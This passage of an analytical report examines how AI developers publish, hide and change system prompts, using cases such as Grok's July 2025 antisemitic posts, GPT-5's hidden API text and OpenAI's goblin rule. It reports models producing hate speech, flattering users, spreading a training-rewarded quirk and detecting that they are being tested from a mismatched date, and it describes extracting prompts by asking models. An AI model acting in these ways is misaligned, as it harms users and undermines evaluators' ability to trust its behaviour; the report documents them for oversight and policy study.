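The measure refers to a single system prompt, although one model may serve several products with different ones. Chan, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, argues that a developer must supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model, partly because a single prompt can mislead. Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a truth-seeking, non-partisan view when users pressed it for a partisan answer, but its API prompt did not. An official who saw only the chat prompt would overestimate the protection. Chan does not think the duty generally extends to prompts written by other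 companies that build on the model.

It is less clear whether developers must also supply later revisions. Measure 7.1 sets no timetable for reporting an edit. Chan infers that developers must keep the submission current, because the code defines a system prompt as text that a model receives before a user interaction begins. On this reading, an outdated text is no longer the system prompt and doesn't satisfy the measure. He says routine updates and unauthorized changes could both make the actual prompt differ from the submitted one. The inference is sensible, but it is one researcher's interpretation, and a developer could reply that the prompt it supplied was correct when it filed the report.

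Chan suggests that the AI Office could ask developers whether their submissions are current and compare them with extracted prompts, keeping in mind that extracted prompts are unreliable. It could also ask for documents describing how a company prevents unauthorized changes. From these, officials could learn who must approve an edit and how the company records the approval, which no public archive shows. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules, including by requesting information, from 2 August 2026.

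The US federal government asks for system prompts when it buys language models. A July 2025 executive order requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. This exception gives vendors some reason to publish their prompts, since an instruction that every user can easily read might fall within it.

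*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply the order. It sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must always request an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. If an agency decides it needs more information, it may request the higher level, which includes system prompts, and ask resellers or other intermediaries about prompts they have added. These disclosures go to the purchasing agency, and the memorandum gives the public no right to see them.

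Vought did not require vendors to report each revision either. A footnote tells agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds enhancements, features or components. A one-sentence edit to a prompt may be none of these. An agency could write a stricter condition into its contract on its own initiative. Agencies need to add the requirements to existing contracts only as far as practicable, and before they exercise any option to extend. Hickok (2026) criticised the weak scrutiny of existing contracts and the reliance on vendors to evaluate themselves. The Department of Energy (2026) has since made the guidance mandatory in its own purchasing. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

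A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for other agencies, included a stricter duty to report changes. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that materially increased bias or weakened safeguards, and to describe the change and its purpose. The duty depended on a change's effect, so it could have covered an edit to an unpublished prompt as well as a retrained model. But a contractor would not have had to report an employee's edit that it hadn't noticed, and it would have had to judge for itself whether an edit it did notice was material.

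GSA revised the clause in June 2026. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm alert, reported that the new version excused contractors from documentation duties where trade secrets were involved. A vendor could try to use such an exception to withhold a prompt. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported that GSA adopted a clause that autumn as a departure from its normal regulations, ahead of formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026).

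Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, says the adopted clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs. Such tests could reveal a change in a model's answers that the vendor never mentioned. But an agency would have to run them often, because testing only when a new model arrives would miss an edit to the existing model's prompt.

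## Text and settings that reach the model without being published

Suppose that in September 2026 a biology student opens Claude in a web browser, selects Claude Fable 5.1, leaves web search and memory on, and asks for help with a virology assignment. At least eight things shape the answer, and Anthropic's archive covers little beyond the first.

| What shapes the answer | What it contributes | What the public can see |
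|---|---|---|
| Core prompt | General rules and facts about Anthropic's products | One version |
| Values filled into the template | The current date and time | The blank, but not the finished text |
| Tool descriptions | What each tool does and how to call it | Not in the archive |
| Blocks for enabled features | Rules for search, memory, files and so on | Not in the archive |
| Reminders | Text that Anthropic adds during the conversation | Names, but not wording |
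| Safety checks and routing | Which model answers | Broad categories, on help pages |
| Settings | For example, how long the model reasons | Occasional announcements |
| Weights | How the model responds to all of the above | Test results, but not the weights |

### The core prompt and the text around it

The student has search turned on, so the chat uses one of the core prompts that Anthropic doesn't publish. Turning search off might not switch it to the published prompt, because Anthropic's *System prompts* page says only that "some" chats without search use that text. The page's earlier wording mentioned no other versions, so readers could reasonably have taken the archive for the complete core prompt. The newer wording is more candid, but it doesn't say how many versions there are or how they differ.

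Even the published prompt is a template. The 9 November entry in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of an archive page whose prompts are in English, has a single blank, near the end, for the current date and time. Fable 5.1's prompt has the same arrangement, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, thinks the reason is caching. A company can reuse the computation for the start of a prompt as long as that start stays identical, so it makes sense to put the part that changes late. The prompt the model receives can change even when the template doesn't, because the values in the blanks and the text around the template can both change.

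Much of the surrounding text describes tools. In April 2026 Willison asked Claude for an exact copy of every tool description it had, and it listed 23 tools, including ones for searching the web, running code, and fetching weather and sports data. He considered these descriptions arguably more important than the published prompt for people who want to get the most out of Claude. In the leaked copy of the Claude 4 prompt he examined for *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the instructions for the search tool alone were 6,471 tokens long.

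Other blocks depend on what the user has enabled. The Opus 5 prompt lists six features that people can switch on or off, such as web search, file creation and memory. If each one added its own block independently, there would be 64 possible combinations, not counting personal preferences and writing styles. To publish the complete system prompt, a company would therefore have to publish the parts and the rules for combining them, as xAI's templates do for a few conditions.

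Changes to the unpublished blocks can matter to users. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared leaked copies of the full prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the older copy, the search rules suggested one tool call for a single fact and five to ten for deeper research. The newer copy only tells Claude to use as many as it needs to answer well. The newer copy also adds an exception to the rules about sensitive personal information, which allows Claude to store what someone pays in rent or on a mortgage or loan. A user might well care about that edit, but the archive doesn't cover that part of the prompt.

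Anthropic hasn't confirmed the leaked copies, but parts of them can be checked against the prompts it publishes. In the copies, Breunig found a new line discouraging words such as "honestly" and the removal of a passage against encouraging reliance on Claude. Willison's comparison of the published prompts shows both changes. This match makes the copies more credible, but it is direct evidence only for the parts that Anthropic also publishes.

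### The rules for ending a conversation

Willison's comparison also showed that a rule had disappeared. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, using a tool called end_conversation. Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't mention the tool and instead tells Claude to stay steady and helpful without becoming submissive. Someone who read only the archive would probably have concluded that Anthropic no longer wanted Claude to end such conversations.

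Willison then asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, and it described detailed rules. If a user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. Claude wrote that these rules came from blocks for particular features and tools, which follow the core prompt and which Anthropic doesn't publish.

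This is a model's account of its own prompt, so it has the same weakness as Grok's accounts of its instructions in May 2025. Claude could have learned the rules in training, or invented an explanation for why Willison couldn't find them. But it didn't simply repeat the old published rule, which required one warning and no attempts to redirect. The account is also consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions of the prompt exist. Most likely, some unpublished text about the tool reached the model.

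It is less clear whether Anthropic moved the rule to the unpublished block, because the block is undated. Anthropic may have been using the block while the published prompt still contained the shorter rule, and later deleted the shorter rule as a duplicate. The 23 tools that Claude listed in April include none for ending a conversation, so the tool may be available only in some chats or models, or the list may have been incomplete.

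### Reminders and changes of model

Some of Anthropic's text arrives after the conversation has started. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic may send Claude a reminder or warning when a *classifier*, a program that sorts messages into categories, flags something or when another condition is met. The prompt lists six: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. The last helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations. Anthropic appends it to the user's message, so even a complete archive of opening prompts would omit it.

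The prompt names these reminders but doesn't include their wording. It also tells Claude that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. Publishing this commitment is useful, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps it without reading the reminders.

A classifier can also change which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated checks examine every request to Fable 5 and 5.1. Many questions about virology trigger them, so the student's request may go to Claude Opus 5 instead. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so a document the student attached could cause the switch even if the question was harmless.

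The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation. The published Opus 5 prompt includes a passage to help Claude explain this to confused users, including Anthropic's figure that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

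The help pages describe the categories, but not the classifiers or their thresholds. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that the company's work on these safeguards includes factoring in "a range of account trust signals". Two people who send the same message might therefore get answers from different models, for reasons neither can see.

The archive sometimes contains hints that these safeguards have changed. The Opus 5 entry for 30 October lists safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (the development of large language models) that Fable 5.1 has and its sibling Mythos 5.1 lacks. The 9 November entry, which describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. The diff doesn't show whether Anthropic removed the third safeguard from Fable, added it to Mythos, or just shortened the sentence.

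Users know about a switch only because Anthropic tells them, and at first it didn't do so for every safeguard. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its system card, a 319-page technical report, disclosed measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. A day later, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), he explained that the measures worked without notifying the user, so a researcher could have received a worse answer and blamed the model or the question.

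After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Its help page now lists this category among those that cause a visible switch. Outsiders learned of the hidden measure from the system card, where Anthropic had disclosed it. The archive of system prompts did not reveal the measure, even though it affected what users received.

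### Hidden text in GPT-5's API

In August 2025, Willison (2025) showed in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that GPT-5 received hidden text through OpenAI's API even when programmers wrote their own system prompts. He sent the words "current date" with no system prompt and got the correct date. A model can't know today's date from training, so something had supplied it. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, GPT-5 still gave the date, but in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden text.

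Andon Labs, a company that tests models in simulations with invented dates, reports the same thing in its post *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*. In one simulation, GPT-5 mini detected that the simulated date, August 2026, differed from its "system date", 17 September 2025. A model can detect from this discrepancy, caused by a single undisclosed line, that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently and disturb the results.

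The rest of the hidden text is less certain. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like a short prompt. It contained the date, a note that code might need to read the model's output, an "oververbosity" setting that put the length of answers at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the unexplained line "Juice: 64". Willison couldn't confirm this wording but suspected it was accurate, partly because similar text had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", it answered that the setting was about 3 out of 10. He had supplied the term but not the number, so the answer is modest support for the leak.

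OpenAI's guide to the prompt format of its openly available gpt-oss models also provides some support. Its example system message contains the current date, a reasoning level and a line listing "valid channels", which separate a model's reasoning from its answer. Hughes's text has the date and a very similar line about channels. This isn't proof either, because a model trained on this format could perhaps have reproduced it from memory. Willison asked OpenAI for official documentation and wrote that he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it.

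Anthropic's API adds text too, although Chan presumed that it didn't. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that when a programmer gives the model tools, the API automatically adds a system prompt that enables the model to use them. For Claude Opus 5.5, this prompt is 286 tokens long in the default mode. Anthropic discloses the length because programmers pay for those tokens, but the page doesn't show the text. Disclosing the length still helps, because programmers know that the addition exists and could notice if its size changed.

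### Changes in settings and training

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing any text. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the tool had got worse. By mid-April, the head of Claude Code had given a partial explanation, saying that Anthropic had lowered the default level of reasoning effort (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three separate changes.

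On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default effort from high to medium so that users would wait less. Software sends this setting to the model's API separately from the prompt. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. Together with other prompt edits, this instruction made the tool worse at coding. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

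A complete archive of Claude Code's prompts would have shown only the third change, six weeks after the first. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting inside the product, but it couldn't have announced the bug, which nobody knew about. The company's engineers could see every prompt, setting and line of code, but at first they struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation. The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Its effect became clear only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Outsiders who see only the model's answers will find it even harder to trace a change to its cause.

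A company can change a model's weights without changing the model's name. By the time OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in about a year, all called GPT-4o. The last one began to reach users on 24 April. OpenAI's tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

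A public revision history of the system prompt would have shown only the Sunday-night edit, which was part of the remedy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Developers often treat training and prompting as alternative ways to fix the same problem.

In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. Anthropic also compared Opus 5 in Claude's chat product, where the system prompt contained safety instructions, with Opus 5 in the API without a system prompt. The model handled harmful requests better in the chat product. A new line in a published prompt may therefore be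 compensating for a weakness in the weights.

### Whether publication pushes instructions out of sight

A company that publishes only part of its prompt has a reason to put embarrassing instructions in the unpublished part. The published archive could then look cleaner while the model still receives the same instructions. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has happened.

The end-conversation rule fits the theory, but nobody has shown that Anthropic moved it, and the company has no obvious reason to hide the rule after publishing a version of it. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, read 29 published versions and got the impression that Anthropic was moving some of the work into tools. His word counts are compatible with this. The published prompt for Opus 4.7 had about 3,700 words in April 2026, and the one for Opus 5 had about 3,200 in July. But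 he doesn't identify a rule that moved, and prompts get shorter for other reasons. He also reports that Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt with no clear drop on its coding tests. Anthropic had never published that prompt in its archive, so it can't have cut the text to hide it from the archive's readers.

At least one kind of rule has moved from unpublished instructions into a published prompt. In May 2025, Claude 4's unpublished search instructions, which had leaked, forbade it to reproduce song lyrics in any form. In September 2026, a long section against reproducing lyrics appeared in Fable 5.1's published prompt, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence. If he is right, legal pressure led Anthropic to publish more about a sensitive subject.

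Developers also have practical reasons to keep instructions outside the core prompt. Tool rules are easier to maintain next to the tools they govern, and loading them only when needed leaves more room for the conversation. OpenAI added hidden text to GPT-5's API although it publishes no system prompts for ChatGPT, so a policy of publishing prompts can't be the only reason companies use unpublished layers.

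A proper test would need dated copies of the full prompt from before and after a rule disappeared from the published part. Breunig's comparison comes closest. In its best example, the passage against encouraging reliance on Claude disappeared from the published prompt, and he found it missing from the same section of the leaked copy too, which suggests that Anthropic had dropped the passage rather than concealed it. The rules for ending a conversation also disappeared from the published prompt but apparently survived in unpublished text, and readers can't tell the two changes apart from the published archive alone.

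## What readers of the published records have caught and missed

People read the published prompts, now with some help from software. Willison has tracked Claude's prompts in Git since April 2026. On 2 September he had Claude Fable 5.1 build an improved tracker that runs automatically once a day.

### How the Claude tracker works

Like the April version, the program copies Anthropic's published prompts into files and gives each file a Git history. Some files track a model family, such as Opus, across releases. Others track a single model, such as Opus 4, whose prompt Anthropic revised twice without changing the model's version number.

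The commits still carry Anthropic's dates rather than the day the program first found each prompt online. Showing both dates would help readers catch unauthorized changes by letting them see how far the public copy lags behind.

Willison finds reading diffs "a bit tiresome", so he has GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, summarise each change in a few bullet points, which people can follow through a feed. Luna receives the full text of both versions and a diff with added and removed words marked, so it can check whether a passage that looks new was already elsewhere in the old prompt. Willison chose Luna partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he didn't trust Claude to summarise its own system prompts, since their contents might influence its opinion of them.

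Luna's instructions are to pick out rules that are new, loosened or surprising, and to skip product lists, typo fixes and rewordings that don't change the meaning. This keeps the summaries short enough to read. A sentence recommending Fenwick Mutual ought to count as surprising, but Luna might well miss an extra name in a product list or an edit that looks like a harmless rewording. Anyone who suspects an omission can still read the full diff.

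The tracker revealed the new rules about song lyrics and the missing rule about ending conversations. It also showed that Fable 5.1's prompt forbids Claude to draw well-known characters, even in code. In the prompt's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison made the same request and got almost the same answer, including the axolotl, so this part of the published text was probably reaching the model.

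Another change tells Claude to refuse to give instructions for making or dosing illegal drugs, but to explain overdose signs and dangerous interactions. It also lists three harm-reduction websites. Willison ran a script over every other Claude prompt on record and found that none linked to a site outside Anthropic's own. If a similar script ran every day, it would flag an edit that sent users to an unfamiliar website, even if nobody was reading the prompts.

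These all look like ordinary policy decisions, and nobody has suggested that an employee made any of them without approval.

### July 2025: readers find a suspicious line

xAI's repository faced a harder test less than two months after it opened. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to the published prompt, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another was the line telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

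On Tuesday morning, the day after The Verge's article appeared, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quoted users who thought Grok had moved to the right. In one reply, Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen, who cofounded CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI's capabilities and dangers, attributed the shift to the new lines in the prompt. He considered them more aggressive than the May version, which had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

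So far, publication had worked much as xAI promised. Readers had found a change within about a day, objected to it and suggested how it was affecting Grok's answers. xAI had presumably made the change on purpose, since it fitted Musk's public complaints that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic memes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Readers already suspected the new lines in the repository, and NBC News pointed to them. Late that day, xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims. (The commit is dated 9 July, probably because of time zones.) Belanger (2025) reports in *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* that Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, one of the people who spotted the deletion, suggested that the line had caused the posts.

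Others reached the same conclusion. Czopek quoted Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who compared the instruction to turning a dial for political incorrectness and getting a flood of such posts. Willison's best guess on 10 July was that the lines about media bias and political incorrectness had caused the problem.

### xAI blames text that it had not published

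xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the bot answers. The update had added "deprecated" instructions, ones that xAI no longer meant to use but had left in its code. xAI posted this explanation from Grok's own account, where the chatbot's automatic replies also appear. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) judged it to be an official statement rather than something Grok had generated.

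The table puts the public reports and xAI's account together, in Pacific time.

| Time | Event | Visible in the repository? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok | No |
| 4–6 July | Grok repeats a stereotype about Jewish executives in Hollywood | No |
| 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update starts adding old instructions to Grok's prompt | No |
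| 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate | No |
| 8 July, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables Grok's replies on X | No |
| Late on 8 July | xAI deletes the line about politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| Late on 11 July | xAI apologises and quotes the old instructions | They were not in it |

The code update was live for 16 hours. *Groks instructies*, a page that reproduces xAI's statement, lists all 11 instructions the update added. They described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for being unafraid of what others think) and required it to mention any news or backstory related to a post. Several were harmless, such as a rule to reply in the language of the post.

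To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran what it called ablations. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and test whether the behaviour changes. xAI identified three lines as responsible:

- One told Grok that it tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
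- One told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging. They also made it reinforce whatever a user had already expressed, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. This explanation is plausible, because a bot that matches the tone of a hateful thread will write something hateful. But xAI gave only the conclusions of its experiments, so outsiders couldn't see how often the bad replies appeared with and without each line.

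In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reported that the line about offending people was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's statement quotes the line in two slightly different forms, "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is". That difference doesn't explain why he didn't find the line, because he also noted that its second half, identical in both versions, was missing.

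Readers of the prompt xAI published in May would have found one of the added instructions familiar. It told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. At least the substance of part of the old text had therefore been public, but the line xAI blamed most prominently had not. That line may date from before the repository existed or come from code that xAI never published, but xAI didn't say which.

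Anyone who checked the repository on 8 July would have found an incomplete prompt and no sign that anything was missing. The public copy also contained a plausible cause of the posts, so readers had little reason to look for another. Willison corrected his guess about the cause on 12 July, four days after the posts, and only because xAI had quoted the missing text.

xAI did not call this change unauthorized, as it had in February and May. It described the addition of the old instructions as an "unintended action" set off by an update. Someone may well have approved the update without knowing what it would do. xAI described its normal tests at length, including tests of Grok's prompt and tools before a release, but it didn't say whether this update had gone through them. It later added new "pre-release processes", which suggests that they had a gap.

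The episode also tested the round-the-clock monitoring that xAI had promised in May. xAI said it noticed the bad replies in the morning and disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m., so the bot kept posting for at least three hours in the meantime.

### Could a prompt alone have caused it?

xAI's explanation doesn't cover everything Grok wrote that week. According to The Verge, Grok had already claimed that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood's major studios and that critics link this to "progressive ideologies". It did so before the new lines appeared in the repository on Sunday, and so more than a day before the code update. Belanger noted that Grok had earlier linked claims of Jewish control of Hollywood to antisemitic myths. Perhaps xAI was already using the new lines before it published them, or had changed something else, a possibility The Verge raised at the time. A single bad answer could also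 be chance, but the code update can't have caused it.

The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified". Musk had written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Johnston pointed to one of the most widely shared examples, in which Grok introduced antisemitism into a thread with no earlier bigoted posts and continued while several users objected. This is good evidence against the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. It is weaker evidence against xAI's longer account, since a bot instructed to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence might write something offensive without earlier bigoted posts to imitate.

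The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes in *13 posts tagged “xai”*, raised a broader objection. He thought it credulous to blame a system prompt at all, because a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Even if the prompt had unlocked the behaviour, he argued, that suggested xAI took a much looser approach to safety.

Musk partly supported this view. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the underlying model that xAI builds Grok on, and Musk promised that the next one would be much better. But xAI stressed in its statement that the cause was independent of the underlying model.

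Both can be true. The added instructions can explain why the worst posts came during those 16 hours. But they don't mention Jews or Hitler, so something about the model must explain why instructions to be blunt and engaging led to posts about them. Researchers could test Bicking's claim by giving the same 11 instructions and the same threads to models from several companies. He cited no such test, but xAI's published list makes one fairly easy to run.

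The line that readers first blamed probably did not cause the Hitler posts on its own. xAI restored much the same permission within days, apparently without a repeat of the posts. This evidence is imperfect because xAI had changed other parts of the system in the meantime, but it fits xAI's account better than the readers' original theory. The published line may still have contributed, since the bot presumably received it together with the old instructions.

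### The published fixes of mid-July

The repository was more useful in explaining Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions, which users noticed soon after xAI launched the model on the evening of 9 July. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a request for a one-word answer on whether Grok supported Israel or Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its log of reasoning steps. It didn't search for his views when someone asked about the best type of mango.

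Readers learned of the behaviour from the log, but the published prompt helped them interpret it. The prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and instead instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok knew xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, and had inferred that his views were relevant. Without a published prompt, readers would naturally have suspected a secret instruction. After the events of 8 July, however, an instruction's absence from the repository was no longer strong evidence that Grok hadn't received it.

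By 13 July xAI had changed the prompt and added a comment to it. In the comment, a developer wrote that taking opinions from the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that xAI was working on a fix to the underlying model. Readers thus learned that xAI considered the prompt edit a temporary fix for a problem in the weights.

On 15 July xAI announced the instruction about "independent analysis" and a fix for how Grok 4 responded when people asked for its surname. Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025) linked to the commit containing the fix, an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. Readers could compare xAI's announcement with the new text the same day.

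Reports differed on whether Grok still had permission to be politically incorrect. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* said the permission was in Grok 4's prompt, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* said xAI seemed to have removed it. The diffs that Neumann, Pi and Singh reproduce show a version of it returning on 12 July, but another account puts its return on 15 July. The most likely reason is that people were reading different files. On 11 July, The Decoder reported that xAI had removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt but not from Grok 4's. Readers can settle such questions from a public repository only if they know which file applies to which product and when xAI began using it.

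### Testing Grok's old prompts

The New York Times later used the repository to compare the effects of different Grok prompts, which doesn't depend on catching an edit quickly. Its reporters ran Grok through the API with prompts that xAI had used at different times, and asked each version the same 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results.

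With the prompts up to 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. It still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

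The reporters also tested a business version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This suggests that the published instructions caused much of the political slant. An outsider could make this comparison only because the old prompts were available.

The method has two weaknesses. The reporters had to assume that the public prompts matched the ones xAI had used, which was false for 8 July. Reconstructing that day's Grok from the repository would have left out the instructions xAI blamed. A model in the API may also differ from the bot on X in its weights or in the text around the prompt. The results are therefore better evidence of what the published instructions do than of what users saw on a given date.

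The Times measured how much the instructions affected Grok's answers. Journalists and users had already noticed the lines added on 6 July and the shift in the answers. The changes the Times measured were apparently deliberate, and some followed Musk's complaints about particular answers.

### Published rules that few people had read

In late December 2025, users began drawing attention to sexualised images of women and children that Grok had made on request. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI hadn't commented for days. An apology was circulating, but Grok had generated it at a user's request.

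In *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, Belanger examined the safety rules in xAI's repository. The rules gave the highest priority to refusing anyone who clearly intended to create or share sexual material involving children. But they also told Grok to "assume good intent" and not to make worst-case assumptions without evidence. One rule stated that the words "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

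Alex Georges, whose company AetherLab sells safeguards for AI systems, told Belanger that "clear intent" was useless as a test because people can easily hide what they want. He said an innocent request could also produce a harmful image because of associations the model had learned from its training data. Georges sells an alternative, but anyone who read the published wording could see the first problem.

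xAI had last updated these rules about two months before Belanger's article. They had been public all that time, but it was the images that led her to them. Nothing suggests that anyone had added the rules without approval.

The rules may not have been the main cause, since outsiders didn't know how much the rules affected the software that made the images. Georges acknowledged that he was making assumptions about xAI's safeguards. When xAI acted on 14 January, it announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Such a filter can work regardless of what is in the prompt.

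### Goblins in Codex

In April 2026, readers of OpenAI's public instructions for its coding tool Codex found a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. In *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, Gizmodo noted that the rule appeared twice and considered whether it might be a trap for detecting attacks on the prompt. Gizmodo thought this unlikely because words chosen for a trap would probably be more random.

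The model's behaviour suggested a simpler reason for the rule. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted the results of a search of his chats with assistants running on GPT-5.5, which showed one of them using the word "goblin" several times in one day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule.

OpenAI published a full explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), on 29 April, a day after Willison and Gizmodo drew attention to the line. It attributes the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors containing creatures. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to responses that didn't use that personality. OpenAI found the cause too late to keep it out of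 GPT-5.5's training, and added the instruction after employees noticed the goblins while testing the model in Codex.

If OpenAI's account is right, the change was therefore authorized. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule, so users can easily check part of that account by seeing whether the creatures return. Nobody outside xAI could run a similar test on the Grok bot of 8 July. The goblin rule was a routine repair, though it looked stranger than anything in Grok's published prompt that July.

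### How the known cases came to light

None of these cases is a confirmed unauthorized change that someone caught first by reading a published prompt, and no such case appears to be publicly known. This is weaker evidence against publication than it may seem, because the only changes to Grok's prompt that xAI has called unauthorized, in February and May 2025, came before it opened the repository. The July failure came closest to a test of publication, but the repository didn't contain the relevant text.

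| Case | Authorized? | Who noticed, and how fast | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump, February 2025 | No, according to xAI | Users, within days | Grok's account of its reasoning |
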